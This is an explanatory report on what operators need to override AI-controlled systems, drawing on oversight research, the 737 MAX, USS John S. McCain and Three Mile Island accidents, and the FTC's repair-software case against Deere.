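# Keeping Operators Able to Override AI-Controlled Systems: Documentation, Diagnostics and Tools

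## What an operator needs in order to override an AI system

Overriding an AI system means rejecting, stopping, replacing or reconfiguring what it is doing. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system day to day; EU law calls the organisation the "deployer". The vendor is the company that supplies the system, its AI model or its controlling software. Operators in water works, hospitals and recruitment offices now work alongside AI systems and usually have some authority to overrule them. To use that authority, they need override knowledge, which has four parts: documentation, diagnostics, tooling and practised skill. Documentation is the manuals, procedures, schematics and known-fault notes that describe how a system behaves and what to do when it fails. Diagnostics are data that show what the system is doing and why, such as fault codes, sensor readings and logs. Tooling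 is the software, keys, credentials and hardware an operator uses to make a change.

An operator can have the authority to override an AI system but lack the means, as in this invented case. At a small water works, an AI controller sets the speed of the pumps that fill a hilltop tank. One night the shift operator sees from an old float gauge that the tank is draining, while the controller holds the pumps at a quarter of their speed. In about 20 minutes the upper part of the town, including the hospital, will lose pressure. The electronic level sensor may be stuck at "full", in which case she should speed the pumps up by hand. But the controller may instead have slowed the pumps because too little water is reaching them, in which case speeding them up will wreck them. Her job description allows her to overrule the controller at any time, but the log that would show which explanation is right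 is on the vendor's server, the manual in the control room describes last year's software, and the button marked "manual" opens a prompt for a password that only the vendor's technicians have.

Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidance for plants of this sort in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They warn that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that recovery takes longer when nobody can explain the model. They ask plant owners to write clear procedures for interventions, plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and agree with vendors on when the operator can switch off AI features. Because the guidance is voluntary, vendors don't have to agree to this.

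### Four kinds of override

What an operator needs depends on what she is trying to do. The smallest override is to reject a single output. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a plant operator who receives an AI warning that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates. She ignores the warning, keeps a spare pump ready and waits to see whether the prediction comes true. She can do this without a special tool, but she needs her own pressure readings and some idea of how often the warnings are wrong. False alarms are common when such systems are new.

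Stopping the system is sometimes simpler still, but a full stop can mean an expensive interruption and an awkward restart. Herrmann observes that people therefore avoid the emergency button and let a doubtful process run on, or improvise a workaround. Some truck drivers, for example, switch off an automatic brake assistant that reacts to cars merging in front of them, then forget to switch it on again. At the water works, a stop that also cut the pumps would cause pressure to be lost sooner.

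An operator who overrides an AI system has to do its job by hand for a while. This takes information about the plant's current state, a procedure, controls that bypass the AI, and recent practice. Practice is the most likely of these to fade once the AI does the daily work.

Reconfiguring or repairing a system means changing the system itself, for example by setting a new threshold, replacing a sensor or returning to an earlier version of the model. Herrmann's plant operator might raise the pressure limit that triggers a warning, then check past cases to see whether the warnings that proved right would still have appeared. To do this, she needs the archive of past cases and write access to the limit.

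| Override | Documentation | Diagnostics | Tooling | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject an output | What the output means; known error patterns | Independent readings to compare with it | A control that discards the output | Judgement in the task itself |
| Stop the system | What state the machine falls into; how to restart it | Confirmation that it has stopped | A stop control that works without the vendor | Drills in stopping and restarting |
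| Take over by hand | Manual procedures and safe limits | Live state of the equipment | Controls that bypass the AI | Regular manual running |
| Reconfigure or repair | Schematics, settings, version notes | Fault codes, logs, past cases | Service software, credentials, spare parts | Technician-level training |

Herrmann's taxonomy instead has six levels, ordered by the mental effort they demand. It covers only temporary interventions, after which the AI resumes, so it excludes emergency stops and lasting reconfiguration. He derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan actions and did not test them on operators. Excluding lasting reconfiguration matters a good deal for questions of access, because that is where an operator most often needs something that only the vendor holds. Herrmann treats repeated intervention as a sign that the system needs reconfiguring. An operator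 who cannot reconfigure it has to keep correcting the same fault by hand.

### The conditions for effective oversight

Override is one half of what researchers call human oversight; the other half is watching the system closely enough to know when to step in. The most useful account of when oversight works comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a team of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers. They take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and they hold that a person is effective in it if and only if four conditions hold:

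- Causal power: the person can establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", which here means the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person has sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would avert it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it through.
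- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, as the role requires.

Causal power and epistemic access depend directly on what the vendor provides. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work. The password-locked "manual" button is also a pseudo-option, although nothing in it is broken. Operators can have enough epistemic access to act even if there is much about the model they don't know. The water-works operator needs to know which of two faults she is facing, but not how the model computes pump speed.

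Self-control depends mostly on factors other than access to information. A manual doesn't help an overseer who is short of sleep, or one whose attention drifts because watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is dull. Fitting intentions depend largely on hiring, incentives and conflicts between roles, but access to information also affects them. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may hold back if they expect to have no good explanation to give. With a readable log, they can explain why they intervened.

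The first three conditions together are also the paper's definition of moral responsibility, which is not meant as a legal one. If that definition is right, an operator without the log or the password is not morally responsible for failing to avert the harm, even if her job description gives her that duty. A vendor that had both and could have acted may be. There is some evidence that people in the operator's position see it the same way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are self-reports, so they don't show how well anyone would have performed.

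Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the word "sufficient" vague, since an operator needs different amounts of knowledge and control for a factory robot than for an admissions tool. As a result, their conditions cannot be used to settle a dispute between an operator who wants the service software and a vendor who thinks a telephone line is enough.

### What the frameworks of 2025 and 2026 refine

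Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the knowledge condition into three parts that an auditor could check. Overseers must have relevant information available in time, detect it among everything else on the screen, and interpret it correctly. If a log stays on the vendor's server, overseers don't have the information. If it arrives as a million unsorted lines, they can't find what matters, and if they see a clear fault code but have no manual to explain it, they can't interpret it. A rule that only required vendors to hand over raw data would therefore not ensure that overseers could detect or interpret the relevant information.

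On action, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer is capable of intervening and whether intervening is feasible at that moment, given the effort, cost and risk. Under capability they list skill, willingness, coordination with colleagues and "authority", by which they mean granted access or permissions. That wording combines the authority a job description gives with the access a password gives, which the water works treats as separate.

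Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they appear, and includes most rejecting, stopping and taking over. Systemic oversight looks at patterns over days or weeks and leads to recalibration, redesign or retraining. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In their examples, developers and system designers do much of the systemic work. In their radiology case, a brain-scan tool errs repeatedly, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. The hospital can stop the tool, but someone else has to repair it. They tried their framework as a documentation template in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. It revealed unclear responsibilities, for instance in hiring, but they did not measure whether oversight improved.

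*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at motivation. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to the work, and exchange with colleagues and the AI. The study was small and the task low-stakes, but it gives a reason to doubt that self-control and good intentions depend only on the overseer's character. People may also find it easier to stay attentive when they can see how a system works.

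*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores countries' AI rules. A policy earns the top mark on override only if the mechanisms for overruling and shutting down a system are clearly defined, well documented and readily available in all relevant scenarios. A policy that grants only a right to intervene would score far lower.

### The time condition

How much access is enough becomes easier to answer when harm has a deadline. Counting from the moment the fault begins, an override succeeds only if

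time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act ≤ time until harm.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses nearly the same sum for crews who must operate equipment by hand after a fire. Its 2007 report, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, counts available time from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody acts, so the clock starts after the crew has noticed the problem. Diagnosis time covers examining the data and deciding what to do. Implementation time includes fetching equipment and procedures, getting to the location, doing the job and checking that it worked. For an operator overriding an AI system, it would also include searching for a cable or a password.

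In an illustrative case at the water works, where harm comes after 20 minutes, the operator takes 3 minutes to notice the falling level. With a current manual and a tool that reads the log, she needs 6 minutes to find the stuck sensor and 4 to bring the pumps up by hand. The total is 13 minutes, with 7 to spare. If she has to call the vendor for the diagnosis, and the answer takes 45 minutes, the total is 3 + 45 + 4 = 52 minutes, and the town has been without pressure for 32 of them. A better alarm would not prevent this, because she would need 49 minutes even if she noticed the fault at once.

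The same sum limits how long a vendor can take to help. If noticing takes 3 minutes and acting takes 4, diagnosis can take at most 13. A vendor engineer who reliably answered within 10 minutes would meet that limit without giving the operator any tool, which is the strongest argument for relying on support contracts instead of access. That argument depends on the answer being reliable. The NRC calls an action feasible if a crew can complete it in the available time, and reliable if different crews can complete it dependably under varying conditions. One success in three attempts shows only that the action is feasible. A support line that is quick on weekday mornings but slow at night is not reliable, and neither is a manual that nobody has practised with.

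An operator can sometimes act before she has a diagnosis, if someone has worked out the response beforehand and written it down. The NRC calls an action "preventive" if the crew takes it on entering the fire procedure, without further diagnosis. At the water works, such a rule might be to check the pressure at the pump inlet if the float gauge and the controller give different readings, and to run the pumps at a fixed speed if that pressure is normal. This can save many minutes, but it requires a working switch and documentation by someone who knows how the system fails.

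The time until harm also varies. In 1978, the NRC took up the question of how much time operators should have for safety-related actions and whether some of those actions had to be automatic (*Item B-17*). In some reactors, operators had to switch the emergency cooling over by hand after a pipe broke, and how long they had depended on the size of the break. Where people could not act fast enough with any realistic amount of access, better manuals would not solve the problem, and the protection has to be automatic. A recruiter who reviews an AI ranking over several days has time to wait for a vendor's answer, and she needs access mainly to check whether that answer is right.

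AI controllers are recent, and few disputes over access to them have produced a public record yet, but earlier disputes over repairing computerised tractors, phones and medical devices have. Owners of these machines could not get the fault-code manual, the diagnostic software or the password. They complained, sued and lobbied, and the resulting court files, agency studies and statutes record what manufacturers withheld, what reasons they gave and what changed when the law made them share. *Secure by Demand* (2025), a guide for buyers from CISA and its partners, describes similar barriers in industrial equipment. It warns of data that the manufacturer keeps where the owner cannot reach it and of warranty terms that limit upgrades and security examinations, and it tells buyers to ask whether operators can do what is needed without depending on the vendor. The repair disputes are most relevant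 to diagnosing and repairing a system, and much less relevant to whether a person will reject a bad recommendation. They also involve machines whose makers could normally explain a fault code, whereas an AI vendor cannot always explain its own model's output.

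## Accidents that turned on what operators knew

The water-works case is fictional, but investigators have documented real accidents in which people could overrule an automatic system but did not know enough to do it well. These systems were simpler and did not use AI. The official inquiries recorded what each crew could see, what it had learned and what it did. Two consecutive flights of the same aircraft provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison.

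### One aircraft, one fault, two crews

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flying as Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The evening before, a different crew had landed the same aircraft in Jakarta after flying it from Bali with the same fault. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, reconstructed both flights in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

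The fault was in a sensor that measures angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A mechanic in Bali had replaced the left sensor on 28 October, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. That false reading set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added this software because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, and it wanted the MAX to feel so much like earlier 737s that pilots would need no simulator training. MCAS worked by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle sets, or "trims", the nose up or down:

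1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold. It took that angle from one sensor only.
2. It then tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed.
3. A pilot could stop or reverse this movement with the electric trim switch on the control wheel.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again if the sensor reading was still high.
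5. Two full cycles without correction were enough to drive the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that function while MCAS was operating. Pilots could still cut all power to the trim motor with two cut-out switches and then trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

The pilots' handbook covered the cut-out switches and the hand wheel in its checklist for a runaway stabiliser, but the manuals did not mention MCAS. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual and the list of differences from older models, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. A regulation barred manuals from including information "not directly related to airworthiness or not under the control of the crew". Boeing reasoned that MCAS ran in the background and that existing procedures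 would cover a failure. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, and its simulator tests did not include repeated false activations.

The pilots also lacked a diagnostic. Boeing had designed every MAX to show an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the delivered software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional gauge. About 20 per cent of airlines had bought the gauge, but Lion Air had not. Boeing found the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

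On the flight from Bali, the left stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and ran for about 96 minutes. The captain gave the controls to the first officer, whose displays were correct, and confirmed against the standby instrument that his own displays were wrong. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain judged this to be a "runaway stabiliser", a fault that 737 pilots learn to handle from memory, and moved the switches to cut-out. A few minutes later he restored the power, but the nose-down trim came back, so he cut the power again and left it off.

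On Lion Air 610, the captain kept the controls and asked the first officer for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not perform them, and found the checklist, which dealt with false speed readings, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the first request. The captain countered more than 20 nose-down movements with the trim switch. He then handed over the controls while the first officer was still working through the checklist, and did not explain the need to keep trimming. The first officer trimmed in short bursts that did not undo each movement. He ended up pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, and the aircraft hit the water about a minute after he took over.

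| | Bali to Jakarta, landed | Lion Air 610, crashed |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS in manuals or training | No | No |
| Sensor-disagreement alert | Missing | Missing |
| Knowledge of earlier faults | Captain had discussed the new sensor with the engineer | No discussion on the cockpit recording |
| People in the cockpit | Two pilots and a third qualified on the MAX | Two pilots, who later sent for an engineer not qualified on it |
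| Pilot flying | First officer, with correct displays | Captain, with false displays, until the last minute |
| Air traffic control | Crew made an urgency call | No urgency call; eight changes of heading to follow |
| Diagnosis | Runaway stabiliser | None |

Neither crew had any documentation of MCAS, so comparing them can't show what documentation alone would have done. The crew from Bali succeeded because its captain recognised a familiar pattern and had a switch that worked whatever the cause. The KNKT still concluded, persuasively, that knowing about MCAS would have improved the pilots' chances. A textbook trim runaway is continuous, but MCAS stopped when a pilot trimmed and restarted five seconds afterwards. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning. A pilot who had read about the restart would have had a good reason to cut power to the trim motor.

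Accounts differ on how much the earlier crew owed to luck. The Jakarta Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (2019) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the flight, that the off-duty pilot told the crew to cut power to the trim motor. The KNKT credits him with the warning but says the captain decided to cut the power. If the newspaper is right, the flight may have been saved because a third expert happened to be aboard.

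The airline also lost information that its own crew had gathered. After landing in Jakarta, the captain logged three warnings but left out the stick shaker and his use of the cut-out switches, which someone had moved back to normal. The mechanic worked on the airspeed and altitude warnings but did not find the faulty sensor. The next crew did not learn that the automation had pushed the aircraft's nose down, or what had stopped it.

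### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told pilots in a bulletin to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if a false angle-of-attack reading trimmed the nose down. Regulators, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass on these instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. Its crew had identified the problem and used the cut-out switches.

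The left sensor had jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. The stick shaker started, the speed and altitude displays disagreed, and once the autopilot had disengaged, MCAS began to push the nose down. The pilots countered with electric trim but did not bring the stabiliser fully back before they cut power to the trim motor. They then could not trim by hand. The engines were still at take-off thrust and the aircraft was exceeding its speed limit, so the air pressed hard on the tail. Leeham News, an aviation site quoted in the discussion thread *Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashes between Addis Ababa and Nairobi*, argued that at such speeds even a slight mis-trim could make the trim wheel impossible to move. Boeing's bulletin mentioned only in a note that pilots could relieve the forces with electric trim before cutting the power.

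Near the end the electric trim was working again, so the switches must no longer have been at cut-out. The crew made two brief nose-up inputs, and MCAS then pushed the nose down for the last time. The KNKT, summarising Ethiopia's preliminary findings, counts four automatic commands but only three movements of the stabiliser, because one command came while the power was off. In terms of the time condition, the crew noticed and diagnosed the fault but acted too late for the action to work.

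Investigators disagree about how much of this was a failure of knowledge. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, Ethiopia's final report gives the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The report also faulted the lack of MCAS documentation for crews. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) called that finding misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months earlier. The agency maintained that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. That may be true of a crew that slowed down early and trimmed fully before using the switches. But these pilots had the procedure in writing without having practiced it, and had to carry it out at low altitude with a stall warning shaking the controls.

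Boeing then changed the software so that pilots needed to know less to override it. According to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, the revised MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never trims beyond what pilots can overcome with the control column. Both Lion Air crews had first responded by pulling back on the column, before they had any diagnosis.

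### USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The destroyer's steering worked from a different console, but the crew believed the ship had lost steering.

Sailors could use the bridge's touchscreens to transfer control of the rudder and engines from one console to another. Shortly before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both course and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the engines at the next console. The sailors unknowingly transferred the steering too. The helmsman turned his wheel, got no response and reported a loss of steering. When told to slow down, the second sailor reduced power on only one propeller, because the two engine controls were not linked on his screen. The uneven thrust helped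 to swing the ship to port. Singapore's investigators, quoted by Marine Link, described "a series of missteps" at the controls.

The NTSB found that the steering was in a backup manual mode that let one console take control without anyone at the other console agreeing. Watchstanders who knew this could have checked whether another console had control of the steering. Several watchstanders had come on loan from a ship with a different steering system, and the Navy had not trained them properly on this one. In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the NTSB traced the poor training and inadequate written procedures to the Navy's weak oversight of the ship.

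The Navy's own summary, from its Naval Safety Command, instead lists inadequate compliance with operating procedures. The two accounts call for different remedies. A ship whose procedures don't explain how to transfer control needs better documentation, while a crew that ignores good procedures needs drills and supervision. Fatigue, which a better manual would not have fixed, makes the causes even harder to separate. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reported that several watchstanders were severely fatigued.

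### Three Mile Island and harmful overrides

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode a safety system that was working correctly. In the cases above, people failed to override a system that was doing harm, or lost track of which controls they had.

At about 4 a.m. one of the plant's two reactors lost its normal supply of feedwater, and the pressure inside it rose. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but stuck open when the pressure fell, and cooling water began to escape. About two minutes later the emergency cooling system started automatically and pumped in more water, but the operators reduced the flow.

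Two readings misled the operators. A light on the panel showed that the control system had signalled the valve to close, and they took it to mean that the valve was closed. A gauge on the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor's water under pressure, showed a high and rising level. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank, so the gauge read high even though the reactor was losing water. They had been trained to avoid overfilling the tank, so reducing the flow seemed the safe choice.

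Other instruments contradicted the light. The drain pipe from the valve was hotter than normal, water was collecting in the containment building and reactor pressure kept falling, as BTW Media's *Three Mile Island control room instrumentation accountability* describes. But the operators had to pick these signs out of many others. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that the control room never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The operators took about 2 hours and 22 minutes to close a second valve and stop the leak.

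Other inquiries had blamed operator error. The President's Commission accepted that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not consider their decision the fundamental cause. It pointed to the factors that had confused them and found that inadequate training had left them unprepared.

The same counterfactual is also the best argument in these four cases for limiting what operators can do. A control that prevented them from reducing the emergency cooling would probably have saved the reactor core. But a rule that locked them out of every manual control would also have stopped them from closing the second valve. They needed an indicator connected to the valve itself to tell which of the two interventions was right. Giving operators more power to intervene without better diagnostics can make them more dangerous.

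### What the US Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020 Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Until then, Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The new law kept delegation but required more disclosure.

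Section 105 of the act, now part of *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447*, applies to transport-category aircraft, which include airliners. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that operates a safety-critical flight control without a command from the crew. This requirement addresses a gap the KNKT found in the certification of MCAS. Boeing had raised the software's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement without updating the main safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

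The FAA must also ensure that flight manuals describe how such a system operates and what the crew should do when it fails or behaves abnormally. For these systems, the requirement reverses the reasoning that kept MCAS out of the manuals, because manuals must now describe software that acts without the crew's command.

The manual provision is a narrow example of an access mandate, a legal duty on a vendor to give operators documentation, diagnostics or tooling. It covers only documentation, and it would have helped the Lion Air pilots more than the Ethiopian ones, who had already received written instructions.

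### What four failures can show about cause

The four accidents in this section were chosen because something went badly wrong, which limits what they can show. An investigator working backwards from a crash will nearly always find something the crew did not know, but flights whose crews knew just as little and landed safely are rarely investigated in as much detail.

Boeing's records, which the KNKT reproduces, list 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker activated, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. One was the Lion Air flight from Bali. The other 29 were on older models without MCAS. In 28 of those, the crew turned back, diverted or flew on to the destination; the crew's decision on the other is unknown. Of the three MAX flights described here, two crashed. The numbers are small and the faults were not identical, but they suggest that the design of MCAS mattered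 at least as much as what the pilots knew, and a safer design might have made the gap in their knowledge harmless.

The investigators' claims about what would have happened otherwise are expert judgements. Researchers could test the claim about MCAS by putting comparable crews in a simulator with the same sensor failure, giving half of them the missing manual page, and counting how many in each group recovered. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the blame belongs to the manual rather than to the first officer's weak handling skills, the missing alert or the incomplete log.

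A single case can disprove a general rule, even if it was chosen for its outcome. Lion Air 610 shows that operators with authority and a working switch may still fail to override a system. The Ethiopian crash shows that a written procedure may not be enough either. Three Mile Island shows that an override can turn a minor fault into a major accident. These cases cannot show how often any of this happens, or how many accidents better access would prevent.

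The evidence that vendors are the reason operators lack knowledge is mixed. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Babcock & Wilcox, which made the Three Mile Island reactor, knew that operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had cut back the emergency cooling too early in 1977. One of its engineers urged that operators get clear instructions, but the President's Commission found that none resulted. But the Navy was responsible for training its own sailors, and the Ethiopian pilots had received Boeing's instructions. The accidents are therefore better evidence that missing knowledge does harm than that vendors are usually the reason it is missing.

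## How repair software tied tractor owners to dealers

The accidents left open how often operators lack knowledge because of a vendor, but a long dispute over tractors gives a more direct answer for one company, Deere & Company. Deere, which sells under the John Deere name, is the largest maker of farm machinery in the United States. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and two states sued Deere in January 2025 (FTC, *Complaint*, 2025), and three more states joined a month later (FTC, *Amended Complaint*, 2025). They alleged that Deere gave its full repair software only to its authorised dealers, so farmers had to go to a dealer for many repairs. Farmers had made similar claims in 2022, and Deere denied them. Deere settled with the FTC and has agreed a settlement with the farmers, so no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

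### A breakdown in the field

A large modern tractor or combine harvester can have more than 20 electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each control a function such as the engine. On such a machine, a typical breakdown might go like this:

1. An engine sensor fails, and the ECU records a fault code that appears on the driver's display. The driver needs no special software to see it.
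2. The ECU may cut the engine's power or shut it down to prevent damage. The driver usually has no way to cancel this, even if only the sensor is broken.
3. Someone has to work out whether the sensor, the wiring or a neighbouring part caused the code. Some of the tests needed dealer software, and so did Deere's database of known faults and solutions.
4. The farmer buys a new part and fits it with ordinary tools.
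5. Some sensors and valves will not work until a technician downloads a file from Deere's server and installs it on the ECU. This is called parts pairing, and only dealers had the software for it.
6. Someone calibrates the new part and clears the code. Certain calibrations also needed dealer software.

A farmer could do all the mechanical work and still have a machine that would not run.

Jared Wilson, who grows corn and soybeans on about 3,100 acres in Missouri, had a similar experience with a Deere combine in November 2022. *Objection to Final Approval of Proposed Settlement*, by his lawyers Musharbash, Larsen and Showalter (2026), gives his account. A dealer's technician first blamed a sensor, then said that one of Deere's improvement programmes required a new ECU. The real fault was in a valve that recirculates exhaust gas. The dealer had the valve in stock from the first day, but Wilson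 could not install it himself because the ECU needed reprogramming to accept it. He waited four days, during which his ripe soybean pods burst in the dry weather and he lost nearly $30,000 worth of crops.

This case failed the time condition, with a deadline of days instead of minutes. Access to the software would have let Wilson fit the valve himself, but it might not have saved all four days, since the dealer's technician had the full software and still got the diagnosis wrong twice.

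There is little evidence on how long farmers typically wait for repairs. The FTC alleges that farmers often cannot get timely service from dealers, but it gives no average wait. Farm Policy News carries one farmer's account of a fertiliser spreader that spent 28 days in a dealer's workshop in 2019. The US Public Interest Research Group, which campaigns for repair laws, estimated that industry-wide repair restrictions cost farmers $3 billion a year in harvests lost to downtime and $1.2 billion in extra labour costs. Musharbash and colleagues cite that estimate but accept that multiplying it by Deere's market share would not give Deere's part of the total.

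### The dealer tool and the customer tool

Deere developed its repair software, Service ADVISOR, for its dealers in about 1999. It began to offer farmers and independent repair shops a reduced version for farm machinery, Customer Service ADVISOR, in 2017. The FTC describes the differences as they stood in early 2025:

| Function | Dealers' Service ADVISOR | Customer Service ADVISOR | What the operator lacked |
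|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic information | Full | More limited | Diagnostics |
| Tests and calibrations | All | Some missing | Diagnostics and tooling |
| Reprogramming ECUs | Yes | No | Tooling |
| Database of known solutions | Yes | No | Documentation |
| Helpdesk with Deere engineers | Yes | No | Expert diagnosis |
| Price | Monthly fee for each dealer location | $3,160 for the first year, $2,560 to renew | |

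Reprogramming was probably the most important gap, because it is the last step in many repairs. Technicians reprogrammed ECUs on Deere farm machinery 1.8 million times worldwide in the year to June 2023. Tools from other companies, such as Bosch and Texa, could not reprogram Deere's ECUs or read and clear all the fault codes, and the FTC alleges that nobody could build a complete tool without Deere's help.

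Dealers reprogrammed an ECU by downloading a finished file and installing it. They could not change the file or see its source code. Deere could therefore have let farmers do the same without revealing its code, which weakens any argument that access to repair tools means giving away trade secrets.

The FTC also quotes a Deere employee who expected the customer tool's price to be "cost prohibitive for nearly all customers". The employee wrote that offering the tool didn't hurt dealers' service business but greatly reduced complaints from customers who felt captive. One employee's remarks don't establish company policy, but the tool's missing functions are consistent with them.

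### How access shrank without a ban

Deere made tractor owners depend on its dealers for some repairs without forbidding anyone to repair a tractor. From the late 1980s, it moved mechanical functions into electronic control units (ECUs). Repairing those functions then required software that could communicate with the ECUs, and only Deere had the information to write a complete version. Deere licensed that version only to dealers, so farmers could no longer finish some repairs they used to do themselves, such as replacing a mechanical part. The same thing can happen with any machine that needs its maker's software for repairs, including one that an AI controls.

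A farmer who sees a fault code often cannot tell whether the repair will require dealer software. According to the FTC, some farmers therefore took machines to a dealer for faults that they or an independent shop could have repaired. The FTC examined codes from 14 families of equipment and found 2,958 that only a dealer could resolve. Of these, 185 (6 per cent) came with a message telling the owner to contact a dealer. A Deere witness said the company kept no list of which codes needed a dealer, and that making one would take, among other work, 16 hours of specialist engineering time for each equipment model.

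The FTC argues that Deere had a financial reason to keep repairs with its dealers, because dealers almost always fit Deere's own parts, while farmers and independent shops use more of the cheaper generic ones. It quotes a Deere executive: "if we get the machine in the shop we can control the parts". Deere's parts profits are blacked out in the public version of the complaint, but Musharbash and colleagues cite a Reuters report that parts and maintenance make up about a fifth of Deere's sales. Dealers also gained from the labour, for which they generally charged $130 to $200 an hour in 2024. An analysis by Deere found only two states where independent shops charged as much as dealers on average.

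Deere gave other reasons for the restrictions: environmental rules, safety and intellectual property. The FTC calls these a pretext and quotes a dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". The remark suggests a motive, but it does not show that the risks were imaginary. The FTC has better evidence in its account that Deere already enables owners to make repairs in other parts of the world, as makers of cars and diesel trucks do in the United States. It adds that Deere's own employees acknowledged US Environmental Protection Agency guidance that any emissions repair tool dealers get should also go to owners and independent shops.

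### Why buyers did not price the restriction in

In theory, competition could solve this problem. If buyers know that a tractor will be expensive to repair, its maker has to lower the price or lose the sale. The maker then loses on the machine what it earns on repairs, so it gains little from the restriction.

The argument depends on buyers being able to estimate the lifecycle cost, which is the purchase price plus all repairs and parts over the machine's life. Suppose each repair requiring dealer software costs $1,500 more than an independent shop would charge. Deere estimates that a combine lasts 17 years on average. Over that time, the restriction would cost the owner $25,500 with one such repair a year, or $102,000 with four. If the machines are otherwise equal, a rival priced $50,000 higher would be a bad buy in the first case and a good one in the second. The buyer has to choose without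 knowing how many of these repairs the machine will need.

The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), brought by independent firms that serviced Kodak's copiers. Kodak argued that it could not have market power over repairs if it lacked market power over the equipment itself. The court rejected that as a general rule. Under the decision, repairs for a single brand can form their own market, known as an aftermarket, if the manufacturer changes its repair policy after customers have bought the machine, or if customers cannot work out the lifecycle cost when they buy.

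The FTC relied on the second situation. Deere answered that farmers had bought their machines with full knowledge of its repair practices, so there could be no lock-in, a state in which leaving a vendor costs more than the customer can bear. It pointed out that the FTC had described those practices in its complaint as going back "for decades".

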